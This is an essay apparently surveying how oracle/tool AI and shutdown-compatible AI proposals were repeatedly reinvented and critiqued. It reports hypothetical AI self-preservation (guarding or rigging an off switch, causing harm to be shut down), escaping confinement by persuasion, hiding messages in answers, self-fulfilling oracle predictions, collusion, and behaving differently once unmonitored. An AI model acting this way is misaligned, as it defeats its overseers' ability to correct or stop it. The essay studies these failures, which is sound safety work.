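Yudkowsky supplied the missing answer about a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn and found that it relied entirely on four parts without explaining how they would work. One works out what the user wants, another predicts the results of actions, a third searches through possible plans, and the last explains the chosen plan.

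The search can't try every plan. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. People can calculate the exact result of any sequence of moves, but by his account it took them 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20. They did it with original mathematics and new code. A tool that improves on human answers would need similar abilities, and the plan it finds would depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

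Explaining the plan is difficult too. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions that nobody can read. Users might therefore require the plan to be understandable, but then the machine would optimise for that as well. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, about a program that optimises its answers for accuracy and low price. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the answer accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

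Chess programs also support Karnofsky's side. However hard they search, they consider only legal moves, so they will never discover the option of acquiring a faster computer. Karnofsky wanted to keep this kind of planning, within a fixed set of options, separate from planning about the machine and its users. He proposed treating the data as fixed and having the tool ask whenever it needed more. This is much less certain to work for open-ended questions. A program that can answer "how should we cure this disease?" has to represent doctors, patients and laboratories, and its plans will include ways to influence them. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post on the dispute, adds that developers might need to give the system goals while building it and then fail to remove them all. The post concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent and that an oracle would be preferable.

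Yudkowsky did not claim that the distinction was worthless, and said in the comments on Karnofsky's post that he didn't mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential". He also admitted in his reply that he had made little progress in saying exactly what people gain when a human approves each suggestion. This was a central question in the dispute, and he had no finished answer that a newcomer could have found.

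Yudkowsky's reply also complicates the explanation that people reinvent the proposal because it is obvious. Karnofsky expected others to think of tools first. Yudkowsky answered that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and several other prominent AI thinkers had not, and that Hibbard and others had each criticised the institute because they thought some other answer was obvious. This seems to conflict with his 2008 remark that people kept reinventing oracles, but that remark was about people who brought him suggestions, while the 2012 list is of established figures. The idea he said nobody found obvious in 2012, a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself, is also narrower than a machine that answers questions. As with Hibbard and Hinton, the amount of repetition depends on how specifically one describes the proposal.

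### Answers that change the world

People act on the answers they read, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post described a problem that this causes even if the machine never lies. Suppose developers reward an oracle for being right, and it can predict how people will react to what it says. It will then choose the answer *a* that maximises:

P(*a* turns out true | people have read *a*)

Suppose somebody asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month. If nobody hears the answer, the chance of failure is 5 per cent. If the oracle predicts survival, the bank has a 97 per cent chance of surviving. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 98 per cent. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy will predict failure, because that prediction is slightly more likely to come true.

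The program in Karnofsky's sketch could have the same problem. Another commenter asked whether its prediction function would estimate what happens if people carry out an action or if the computer recommends it. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke published a way to separate the two questions for forecasts. An automatic process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the event is over, and developers reward the oracle only on those occasions. The oracle then has an incentive to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so in the bank example it would predict that the bank will survive. This removes the incentive for self-fulfilling answers but doesn't make every answer safe to act on. It also doesn't work for advice, because a plan has no results to score if nobody reads it.

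Armstrong had by then been studying oracles for years. Karnofsky disputed the assumptions of *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, begins by calling the idea "often proposed" and describes how easily an oracle might talk its way out of confinement. It cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded the other player to release him in three of five attempts.

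Armstrong responded by combining many imperfect precautions. One is to restrict what the oracle can say. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, while a probability to three significant figures can carry about 10, which leaves roughly six times as much room for a hidden message. Another precaution is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the oracle's answers. If a thousand checked answers are all true, the rate of false ones is probably below 0.3 per cent, because at that rate there would be only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. But a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 300 false answers in 100,000. The sample also provides no direct evidence about questions too hard for people, a difficulty that ELK later made precise.

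Armstrong also made the best general case for oracles. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would disagree about what a safe autonomous AI should do, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Developers therefore don't have to settle what is good, which he thought made the problem "many orders of magnitude" easier. The argument doesn't depend on that estimate.

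Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) weakens this argument in two ways. A machine that can answer any question in ordinary language already understands people very well, so its builders could probably also make one that grasps human intentions reasonably well. The oracle might therefore save less work than Armstrong supposed. Bostrom also suggested that an explicitly agent-like design could be more predictable and transparent than a tool whose goals nobody had written down. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary, describes his comparison of oracles and tools with "genies", which carry out commands, and "sovereigns", which act on their own. Another reader's notes, *From Superinelligence*, record his concern that an oracle gives its operator great power and offers little protection if the operator is foolish. Karnofsky had conceded this danger to Tallinn.

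### Pressure to let the system act

A tool stays a tool only if people keep carrying out its suggestions themselves. In 2012 a systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post called the move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression" in his work. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

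The temptation to remove human approval grows as systems improve. Suppose a machine needs one minute to work out each step of a task and a person needs four minutes to approve it. The machine completes 12 steps an hour with approval and 60 without it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, it completes fewer than 15 steps an hour with approval and 600 without it. Requiring approval now makes the task take about 40 times as long, up from five times, even though the person is no slower than before.

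Karnofsky's answer was to relax supervision gradually. People would start by reviewing a tool's requests for data, then drop individual checks once experience in that area showed they were safe to skip. Applied to actions, this would let people keep reviewing the few they can't undo, which would take much less work than reviewing everything. This does meet the complaint that a human must approve every trivial step, though it wouldn't help if a system behaved well in every test and differently once people stopped checking.

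Gwern Branwen made the most developed form of the economic argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He accepted the familiar point that agents outcompete tools wherever speed matters, and added that agents would also be more intelligent. A system that can choose its own actions can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think, when to consult a database and how to redesign itself, and each of these choices improves its answers. So even someone who only wants good answers has a reason to make the system more of an agent. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that answering requires planning, but Branwen connected the claim to machine-learning techniques that people could examine and test.

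Defenders of the proposal can point to a gap in his argument. A program that decides which part of an image to examine next is choosing actions, but those actions don't extend beyond the image. Such a system can gain much of the benefit Branwen describes without having money or long-term plans. Developers would still have to keep these useful choices from expanding into dangerous ones. Web access makes this hard, because many websites let visitors do more than read.

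The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a safe design doesn't help if a rival builds something else. Karnofsky accepted that somebody might release an agent to get ahead, but thought that anyone so reckless wouldn't use a theory of safe agents either. If he was right, the remedy is to prevent such launches, whichever safe design cautious developers choose. One commenter countered that cheap computing would eventually let a student build an agent, leaving the world to rely on "a mere gentleman's agreement". Neither side had a technical solution. They disagreed about whether developers and governments can enforce restrictions, and reading all the literature on oracles wouldn't settle that.

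### AI services and Scientist AI

Two later proposals abandon the idea of a single machine that must only talk. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of imagining any superintelligent system as a rational agent with its own goals. He proposed thinking instead about AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a design. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could speed up the improvement of AI without any one system rewriting itself. This was a direct alternative to the scenario Tallinn had considered more likely.

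Drexler's services may act on the world, so he gave up the strict rule that an oracle only answers. Safety in his proposal depends on limits to each task and on how people divide the work. He argued that developers could prevent question-answering systems from colluding by making them different enough and limiting their communication. Armstrong had suggested a smaller version, in which several oracles answer the same question separately, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. Bowkis and colleagues later warned about correlated errors, which are a serious difficulty for both proposals because similar systems may make the same mistake without communicating.

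Drexler's answer to competition was that services could do whatever people wanted a general agent for, so there was little reason to build one. Developers have since put a lot of effort into general agents, which counts against his forecast of what they would want. But many of those agents still work on bounded tasks within larger systems, much as he imagined.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, proposed with colleagues what they called a Scientist AI. It has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, which it gets by weighting each theory according to how well the evidence supports it:

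P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories under consideration. Suppose two theories are equally well supported, but one gives a planned experiment a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it a 40 per cent chance. A system that picked one theory might choose the first and report a risk of only 1 per cent. Weighting the two equally gives 20.5 per cent, so the answer still shows a substantial risk.

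Bengio and colleagues wanted to train the system to explain observations rather than to imitate or please people. They also proposed using it as a guardrail that would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Unlike earlier oracle proposals, this responds to the argument about competitors, because it accepts that others will build agents and uses the question-answerer to check them, though somebody still has to persuade those others to install it. In June 2025 Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero to develop the approach.

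The guardrail also brings back older problems. It blocks an action whenever an estimate passes a threshold, which makes it a small version of Tallinn's "master" program, although it has much less power because it can only refuse actions, not choose them. The system must also be what ELK calls a direct translator, not a human simulator. Training it to explain the world doesn't guarantee this, because human beliefs are part of the world it learns to predict.

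### What each author knew and added

| Work | Did the author know earlier versions? | Earlier argument that applies | Did the author deal with it? | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes, people kept proposing them to him | Bostrom thought oracles might be important for safety | Partly; he rechecked the idea "every year or so" | A good answer requires a powerful search |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Yes, he cited the 2008 post and the oracle paper | Answers require planning; a simple program can turn a tool into an agent | Partly | Splits calculating from carrying out |
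| Yudkowsky's reply, 2012 | Yes | Ordinary software separates the two steps | Mostly, but he left the value of human approval open | Shows where a "simple" tool hides hard problems |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | Yes | A boxed AI can persuade people to release it | Partly, with layers of precautions | A systematic study of controls |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, he had co-written the oracle paper | Safe oracles need less agreement about values | Partly; he thought oracles might save less work | Compares oracles with agents and tools |
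| Branwen, 2016 | Yes, he was answering the tool proposal | People could limit a system's powers or agree not to build agents | Partly | Choosing actions also improves learning |
| Drexler, 2019 | Yes, he was criticising the usual picture | Competitors will build agents | Yes, by arguing that services make them unnecessary | Many bounded systems in place of one mind |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, at least one of them | Competitors will build agents; users will connect answers to actions | Partly, with the guardrail | Weighs rival theories and checks other systems |

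Bengio's group very likely knew of at least some of the earlier work, because one co-author, Michael Cohen, had already published a design for an AI confined to a sealed room. This doesn't establish what the other co-authors had read.

None of the eight is a clear case of someone reinventing the proposal because they hadn't found an existing answer. The forum threads of 2011 and 2012 are better candidates, because other readers had to link to Yudkowsky's answer, which was three years old and on the same site. Karnofsky's revival of the proposal was informed and useful. He read the standard answer, explained why it didn't persuade him, and got a much better answer in reply. If a mentor had dismissed the idea as old in 2011, the institute might have taken longer to write its arguments down.

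Some later additions were progress because they changed what each side has to show. Rewarding an oracle only for unread forecasts removes the incentive in the bank example, so critics must find a different failure. After Branwen's argument, defenders have to explain how a system could learn efficiently with so few choices. The debate about competition has changed less. The guardrail is a new response, but the question of who would make everyone use it is close to the one in the 2008 comments.

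Credit depended more on who named the idea than on who had it first. Another wiki entry, LessWrong's *Tool AI*, credits Karnofsky with coining the term, although he had himself pointed to Bider and Legg. Anyone who searches for "tool AI" will find the entry, which summarises Yudkowsky's reply and links to Branwen's essay, but someone who thinks of the same system as an "adviser" may not. A new name makes an idea look original and can also hide the objections to it, even when the person who chose the name had read them.

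References are an imperfect guide to what authors have read, since authors may leave out work they know or cite a paper after reading only its abstract. Karnofsky is unusually easy to judge because he quoted the passage he disagreed with and published his correspondence. The other authors are not typical newcomers either, because Armstrong, Sandberg, Bostrom and Drexler all worked at the same Oxford institute, where they could learn of one another's ideas without searching for them.

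The record also leaves out the people who were helped by the documentation. Someone who thought of an oracle in 2013, found the 2008 post and dropped the idea would have had no reason to publish anything. If 90 people did this for every 10 who posted the idea, the forum would contain only the ten repetitions. Even the backlinks to Yudkowsky's post are incomplete, because they come only from threads where somebody thought the newcomer was worth answering and remembered where the answer was.

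## A second proposal through the record: an AI that accepts being switched off

Most of the people who wrote about oracles knew the earlier versions, but several worked at the same institute. Proposals for an AI that lets people switch it off have come from a more varied group, including AI safety specialists, philosophers, a computer science professor and a blog's writers. Their records make it easier to see whether experience stops people from repeating old ideas.

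The usual objection to proposals for an AI that accepts being switched off is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a small formal puzzle called the shutdown problem. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and asked what it would have to value to meet five conditions:

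- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get others to press it.
- It builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button because it was a simple case, and failure to solve it would show how little anyone understood about machines that accept correction. They did not expect anyone to fit a real machine with such a button.

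### A correction that makes the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on oracles, had suggested the main idea five years earlier in *Utility indifference* (2010). He described a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaves. A clever AI would deal with the guard or the detonator before misbehaving. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do this, and people could still destroy it.

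Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if nobody presses its shutdown button and 2 if somebody does, and both are equally likely. Its expected utility is 6 units. If guarding the button uses up one unit but cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 units, so it will guard the button.

Designers could make shutdown more attractive to the agent, but they can easily make it too attractive. If shutdown is worth 15 units, the agent will give up some utility to make its programmers more likely to press the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues warned that it might even cause harm deliberately to get them to press it.

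Armstrong's solution was to add a correction to the agent's utility in the shutdown case. In the 2015 version, the agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown utility plus:

correction = E(normal utility | no press) − E(shutdown utility | press)

E stands for the expected value, given the action the agent is considering. In the example, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent gets 2 + 8 = 10 units after a press, the same as without one. Guarding the button would reduce its normal utility to 9 and the correction to 7, so it would get 9 units whether or not the button is pressed, one less than if it left the button alone.

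The formula recalculates the correction for each action so that the agent stays indifferent to shutdown as its prospects change. An agent that wins a lottery, for example, has more to lose from shutdown, so a correction fixed at 8 would no longer keep it indifferent.

### Failures that the proposers found

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent meets the first condition and never gives up anything to change the chance that somebody presses the button. They also proved that, until somebody does, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody ever will, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

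Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If it makes the machinery respond to the button, it expects 10 units normally and 2 after a press. If it skips this step, it saves a little time and expects 10.1 units normally. But a press would then leave the machinery running, which scores −1,000 on the shutdown utility. The correction rises to 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, so the agent expects 10.1 units whether or not anyone presses the button. So it skips the step, and would do so however bad the result of a press.

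The correction also fails in a simple coin toss. The agent gets 10 units for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the normal utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after tails, so the agent builds the arm to raise its expected utility from 5 to 10. An agent without access to its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

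Armstrong's 2010 version made the agent indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that was independent of everything before it and so revealed nothing about the coin. The trick is possible with a button that people press because whether they press it can depend on what the agent does. A reader had raised a similar objection with Armstrong on a forum while the 2010 version was still his latest. In the reader's example, the agent arranges for someone to try to kill it unless it wins the lottery, and then values its prospects as if it had already won. Armstrong offered to keep talking until they were both satisfied.

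In another early discussion, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong considered changing the agent's beliefs about the event instead of its utility. He thought this unwise because a superintelligence might work out that people had made it believe something impossible. The 2015 proof showed that the correction makes an agent act as if it held such a belief.

Armstrong's report ended with a warning that "great care must be used to maintain indifference with a self-improving AI". He developed the idea further in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) and co-wrote *Corrigibility* with three others. According to *Corrigibility*, his version avoids the failure with the machinery but still makes the agent take bad gambles. In this case, the proposer knew the objections first-hand because he helped write them down.

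People outside the group had a harder time. Someone posted *Utility Indifference (2010) by FHI researcher* on LessWrong after noticing that the forum "has not yet linked" to Armstrong's report. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explainer, calls the 2015 paper's notation "clunky" and says it makes fairly simple results less intuitive. The forum's wiki entry on *Utility indifference* is more helpful to a newcomer because it labels one version as flawed and gives a rule of thumb for spotting the danger: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

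### Later designs by specialists

*Corrigibility* also rejects two simpler proposals early on. One is to penalise deception and interference with the button, which Soares and colleagues thought would encourage the agent to look for tricks the penalties didn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its own goal. Their example is an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can stop it by saying they are unhappy. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

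Nearly two years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues made uncertainty the basis of the off-switch game. Suppose a robot's planned action has a 60 per cent chance, by the robot's estimate, of being worth 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 2 units if the robot acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits for a person who knows the action's actual value and will switch the robot off if the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, so the robot has an incentive to keep the switch working.

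This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. If the person presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1 unit, and the robot does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues knew the 2015 paper, so they were knowingly reviving a rejected idea. Their new argument for it was that the switch gives the robot information. But they assume that the designers have correctly described what the robot is uncertain about, and in the example of the drugs the designers haven't.

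In 2019 Koen Holtman tried to fix the correction term, which the agent had no reason to maintain. He added a safety layer that the agent, in his mathematical model, has a reason to protect. His proof covers a large class of possible worlds but excludes hostile ones, where something is strong enough to break the layer.

Wentworth, whose account of newcomers' first ideas appears above, published a design with David Lorell in January 2024. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (johnswentworth, 2024) doesn't yet aim to solve the whole shutdown problem. The AI consists of two subagents with different goals, one for when the button has been pressed and one for when it hasn't. Both subagents must agree on every action, so neither can sacrifice the other's goal. Each also treats the state of its button as settled, using an operation from the mathematics of causation that ignores whatever might cause a press.

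A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* remembered an earlier objection, that an agent might rig its own button, and asked whether it applied. The respondent confirmed that the reader had remembered correctly and explained that an agent that ignores the causes of a press gains nothing by building an arm to control the button. Soares's institute had considered this technique before, the respondent added, but apparently without subagents. The respondent also admitted that the design probably inherits the usual problems of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. The reader got a precise answer because both people knew the earlier objection.

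The philosopher Elliott Thornley extended the 2015 theorems and tried to interest decision theorists in the problem. Thornley defines the problem with three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This shorter list omits the condition on machines the agent builds.

Thornley's solution replaces indifference with a lack of preference. An agent that is indifferent between staying on and shutting down will prefer staying on if offered an extra penny to do so. But someone who can't choose between two very different careers usually still can't choose if one pays a penny more. Thornley wants agents that lack a preference in this sense between any two futures in which they shut down at different times. They can still have preferences between futures in which they shut down at the same time,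 which is how they get work done.

This avoids the need for an exact balance. Supporters admit that it is hard to ensure such agents always prefer to build machines that accept shutdown. They answer that the easiest machine for an agent to build is a copy of itself, and that the agent won't accept a loss to hide what it is doing. *Corrigibility* had named these successor machines as an unsolved problem, and the answer is still only partial.

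Another objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent might manipulate the button through a series of choices that each look permissible. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* works through this failure and mentions that its author learned the name for it, "trammelling", from a post by someone called Sami. Specialists can meet the same failure under different names, and here a post by a colleague in the same small group made the connection.

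Thornley has kept his own documents up to date. His post *The Shutdown Problem* has a note at the top that directs readers to a newer version. He also renamed the Incomplete Preferences Proposal the POST-Agents Proposal, so someone searching for the old name may miss the latest arguments. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes training simple agents to choose at random between futures of different lengths.

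### Agents that want to shut down

*Corrigibility* treats an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed as a failure, but other people have suggested building one on purpose. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter studied an idealised learning agent for which death counts as zero reward. If all its other rewards are negative, it prefers death. This was a theoretical result about one mathematical model, so people interested in practical proposals could easily miss it.

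On 19 May 2023, Eric Zhang posted *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* on LessWrong. The name comes from a creature in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that exists to complete one task and then vanishes. Zhang's AI would want to shut down above all else, but could do so only by solving a difficult problem. A useful but limited AI could not solve it and would carry on working, while a dangerously capable one would solve it and switch itself off. "I'm not sure if this has been proposed elsewhere", Zhang wrote, adding that he had posted early to avoid spending too much time on ideas that others had already covered.

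Twelve days later, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson posted *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a draft with the same basic idea. They suggested locking the shutdown button in a safe that an AI could open only by cracking codes. People would offer to open the safe in exchange for work. If the AI learned to hack, it would use the skill to shut itself down before doing any harm. The draft cites fifteen works and belonged to a series written for a fellowship, so they had probably begun before Zhang posted. LessWrong's *Tripwire* page lists a third post, about a "shutdown incentive", from 23 July, so all three appeared within ten weeks.

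The usual statement of the problem may explain this clustering. Zhang presented it as a choice between two dangers, an AI that prevents shutdown and one that seeks it, and proposed deliberately choosing the second. Anyone who learns that designers must balance the two could easily think of favoring one on purpose. *Corrigibility* could therefore suggest the proposal to readers as well as warn them about it. One commenter on Zhang's post said that he had already had the idea, but didn't think it much safer than giving an AI any other apparently harmless goal. He used the field's jargon fluently, so he was hardly a newcomer. He had still come up with the proposal, though his experience helped him reject it.

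In March 2026, Vincent Conitzer, who runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a more detailed version in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. He would put the AI inside two sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. The inner one is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it and reach a shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, developers could set up a website that shuts the AI down if the AI causes even one visit to it, so that the AI would use its first unrestricted access to the web to switch itself off.

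Conitzer names work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and especially by Goldstein and Robinson, as the closest to his own. He also worries that after each shutdown, people might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until they had an AI that could do harm before it could reach its button. They might also come to depend on a helpful AI that one day discovers how to shut itself down.

In August 2026, *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment We Came up with by Looking*, a post on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, proposed the idea again. The post drew on a list of cases in which AI systems exploit loopholes, including a game-playing agent that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. It concluded that developers could use a machine that wants to die, and said this could only be called "Meeseeks alignment". It named no earlier proposer. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft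 had suggested almost the same name three years before.

That looks like a clear case of reinvention, but the wording is similar enough to raise doubt. Goldstein and Robinson contrast a resource-gathering paperclip maximiser with an AI that has access to its off button and "will simply push it and be done". Slime Mold Time Mold draws the same contrast, and its machine "just presses it and is done". This may be a coincidence, or the writers may be repeating something they had read without knowing or remembering where it came from.

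### How readers corrected the authors

No commenter on Zhang's post pointed him to an earlier proposal. Goldstein commented with a link to his own draft 19 minutes after publishing it, so he knew of Zhang's version by then. The comments still improved the post. When one reader worried that an AI wanting not to exist might suffer, Zhang added this to his list of potential problems. Another suggested using the idea only as an alarm to detect when new systems had become dangerously capable, and Zhang agreed that this version was better and needed fewer assumptions.

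Two commenters told Goldstein and Robinson that their idea was old. One wasn't sure who had proposed it first. The other, Gwern Branwen, who wrote the 2016 essay on tool AI, pointed to the draft's own citations. Goldstein replied that Soares and colleagues had considered shutdown-seeking agents only briefly before dismissing them, and asked for a reference to anyone who had proposed them. Branwen answered, "I haven't bothered to track the idea because it's not useful".

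An academic who described himself as a relative outsider to the forum objected strongly. He said that when he reviewed a paper that seemed unoriginal, he thought it was his job to find the published work that had made the same proposal. If he couldn't find one, he didn't criticise the paper on those grounds. Another commenter said he remembered the earlier discussions well but couldn't find them among "10 years of online discussion in which many different terms have been used". The only earlier proposal anyone in the thread supplied that the draft had missed was Zhang's, which a comment linked to about 15 hours after the draft appeared.

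Readers were much better at passing on objections. Several pointed out that an AI could get people to shut it down by doing something terrible, such as killing thousands of them. *Corrigibility* had made this point eight years earlier. The draft cites that paper but doesn't fully answer this objection, the paper's most serious. Goldstein and Robinson mainly discuss a milder version, in which the AI manipulates people and the only result is that it shuts down. They suggest in a footnote that developers could deter harm with two buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown and one for a "sad" shutdown that the AI wants to avoid.

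Branwen also asked what shutdown would mean for a system that runs as many copies and can train new models. If an AI cares only about ending "itself", it may leave behind versions that don't want to shut down. Goldstein answered that an AI building a successor would face the same alignment problem as people, and would therefore want the successor to seek shutdown too. Branwen replied that the AI's goal gives it no reason to care what other AIs do. Neither persuaded the other, but the thread shows where they disagree.

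The journal accepted the finished article on 30 December 2023, seven months after the thread. The introduction to *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) still describes manipulation as the main challenge and calls it "not so serious". The authors had plenty of time to respond to the readers, so by then they knew the objections and disagreed with them.

Comments depend on people reading one another's work closely, which people often don't do. In a discussion under *EJT's Shortform*, Thornley's page of brief posts, one participant apologised for only skimming another's post and admitted that he might be missing important details. The only comment stored with the 2026 blog post doesn't mention any earlier version of the proposal.

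### What each author knew and added

The four questions from the history of oracles give these answers for the main proposals.

| Work | Did the author know earlier versions? | Earlier argument that applies | Did the author deal with it? | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2010 | He cites warnings about the danger, but no earlier solution | An AI will seize control of its off switch | Yes, but he warned about self-improvement | The correction term |
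| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Yes, Armstrong was one of them | Self-improvement may undo indifference | Yes, by proving how it fails | Five conditions to test any solution |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | Uncertainty fails if designers describe the goal wrongly | Not fully | The switch gives the robot information |
| Holtman, 2019 | Yes | The agent won't maintain its button | Yes, within his model | A safety layer that the agent protects |
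| Zhang, 2023 | Apparently not | An AI may do harm to get itself shut down | Partly; he lists killing the operators as a risk | Separate tripwires for separate abilities |
| Goldstein and Robinson, 2023 | Yes, in published papers | The same | Partly | Shutdown as payment for useful work |
| Wentworth and Lorell, 2024 | Yes | The agent may rig its button | Yes | Two subagents that must agree |
| Thornley, 2024 | Yes | Exact indifference is fragile; successors may resist shutdown | The first yes, the second partly | Lack of preference in place of indifference |
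| Conitzer, 2026 | Yes | An AI may do harm to get itself shut down | Partly | A weak sandbox inside a strong one |
| Slime Mold Time Mold, 2026 | They name none | The same | Partly; dying must be easier than killing | Examples from game-playing agents |

The specialists mostly extended or repaired earlier work. They may still have old ideas but drop them before publishing, as the commenter on Zhang's post did. They also had help that a newcomer lacks. Thornley's acknowledgements, for example, include both Soares and Wentworth. Goldstein and Robinson were experienced philosophers and had read the main papers, but they couldn't have known what regular users of the forum half remembered. Knowing a particular group's discussions seems to have mattered at least as much as research experience.

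### Late transmission or failed transmission?

A late comment can still pass on existing knowledge to an author who is revising, even if nobody agrees with the objection it raises. Goldstein and Robinson heard the strongest objections months before their article was final, and the reader of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal cleared up a known failure with one question.

Telling an author only that an idea is old, even when this is true, fails to pass on knowledge because it gives the author nothing to read and no reason to change the proposal. It can also discourage someone whose version is different, since nobody can compare the two versions if the earlier one can't be found.

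Comments also did little to help the next person with the same idea. The 2023 threads had collected most of the standard objections in one place, but the 2026 blog post shows no sign that its writers had seen them. Conitzer, however, cites Goldstein and Robinson's paper. The academic in their thread had argued that publishing an idea is useful even if it has appeared somewhere obscure, because it gives other researchers something to cite. The commenters who remembered older versions had not provided a reference.

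## Newcomers' forum posts and language models that generate ideas

Zhang's post about tripwires improved because readers commented on it. Many newcomers to LessWrong never get comments, because moderators read every first submission and turn down a large share. The forum publishes what it rejects, so anyone can read proposals that would go unrecorded elsewhere. Since 2025, language models have written many of these posts in whole or in part, which makes the rejected posts a poor guide to what newcomers think. But researchers can directly test whether the models repeat old ideas. Developers train them on much of the literature that a newcomer hasn't read, so if they still repeat old ideas, lack of access can't be the whole reason.

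### How LessWrong screens first posts

Until 2023, LessWrong's moderators usually approved weak first posts and then voted them down. That year, AI became a mainstream topic and many more newcomers arrived. In the discussion under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one moderator suggested limiting everyone by default to one comment a day and one post a week. The team decided to reject more submissions and to do so publicly.

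*[New] Rejected Content Section* explains how this works. A member of the team reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. If the answer is no, the moderator ticks one or more reasons on a form, and the author receives a standard explanation for each. The submission then goes into a public log, where readers can look for good posts that the moderators misjudged. Two of the reasons concern repetition:

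- "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" (American colleges often number their introductory courses 101). The message asks for good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or some use of earlier discussion, and sends the author to introductory reading.
- "Not addressing relevant prior discussion". The post ignores earlier discussion that much of the forum's audience already knows. This also covers posts that attack a position without saying who holds it.

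One moderator described 101-level material as questions and comments that people wouldn't make if they had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the existing discussion of tool AI and a few other basics. Karnofsky's 2012 post probably wouldn't have counted as 101-level, because he quoted the earlier argument and explained what he thought was wrong with it. The same proposal would probably count as 101-level if someone posted it today without mentioning Yudkowsky's reply.

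Neither reason measures reinvention cleanly. The first covers both low quality and familiarity, so a clear retelling of an old idea and a muddled new one can receive the same message. The second is closer, but it doesn't separate people who don't know the standard objection from people who disagree with it. In 2023 a commenter asked the team to distinguish people who are unaware of the basics from people who criticise them.

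The same moderator also argued that the right standard depends on how many newcomers are arriving, since a forum can absorb only so many weak posts before its regular readers leave. If a forum can absorb 80 first posts a month, moderators reject 20 per cent when 100 arrive and 80 per cent when 400 arrive, even if the newcomers know as much as before. A rising rejection rate therefore has the same defect as the raw count of duplicates in the newcomer model above, because growth alone can produce it.

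### Posts written with language models

In the spring of 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from submitting any text from a large language model (LLM). Established users could use an LLM's help if they vouched for everything in the result and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. A moderator said at the time that four or five LLM-written posts were arriving each day and that they were "very evidently much worse" than the others.

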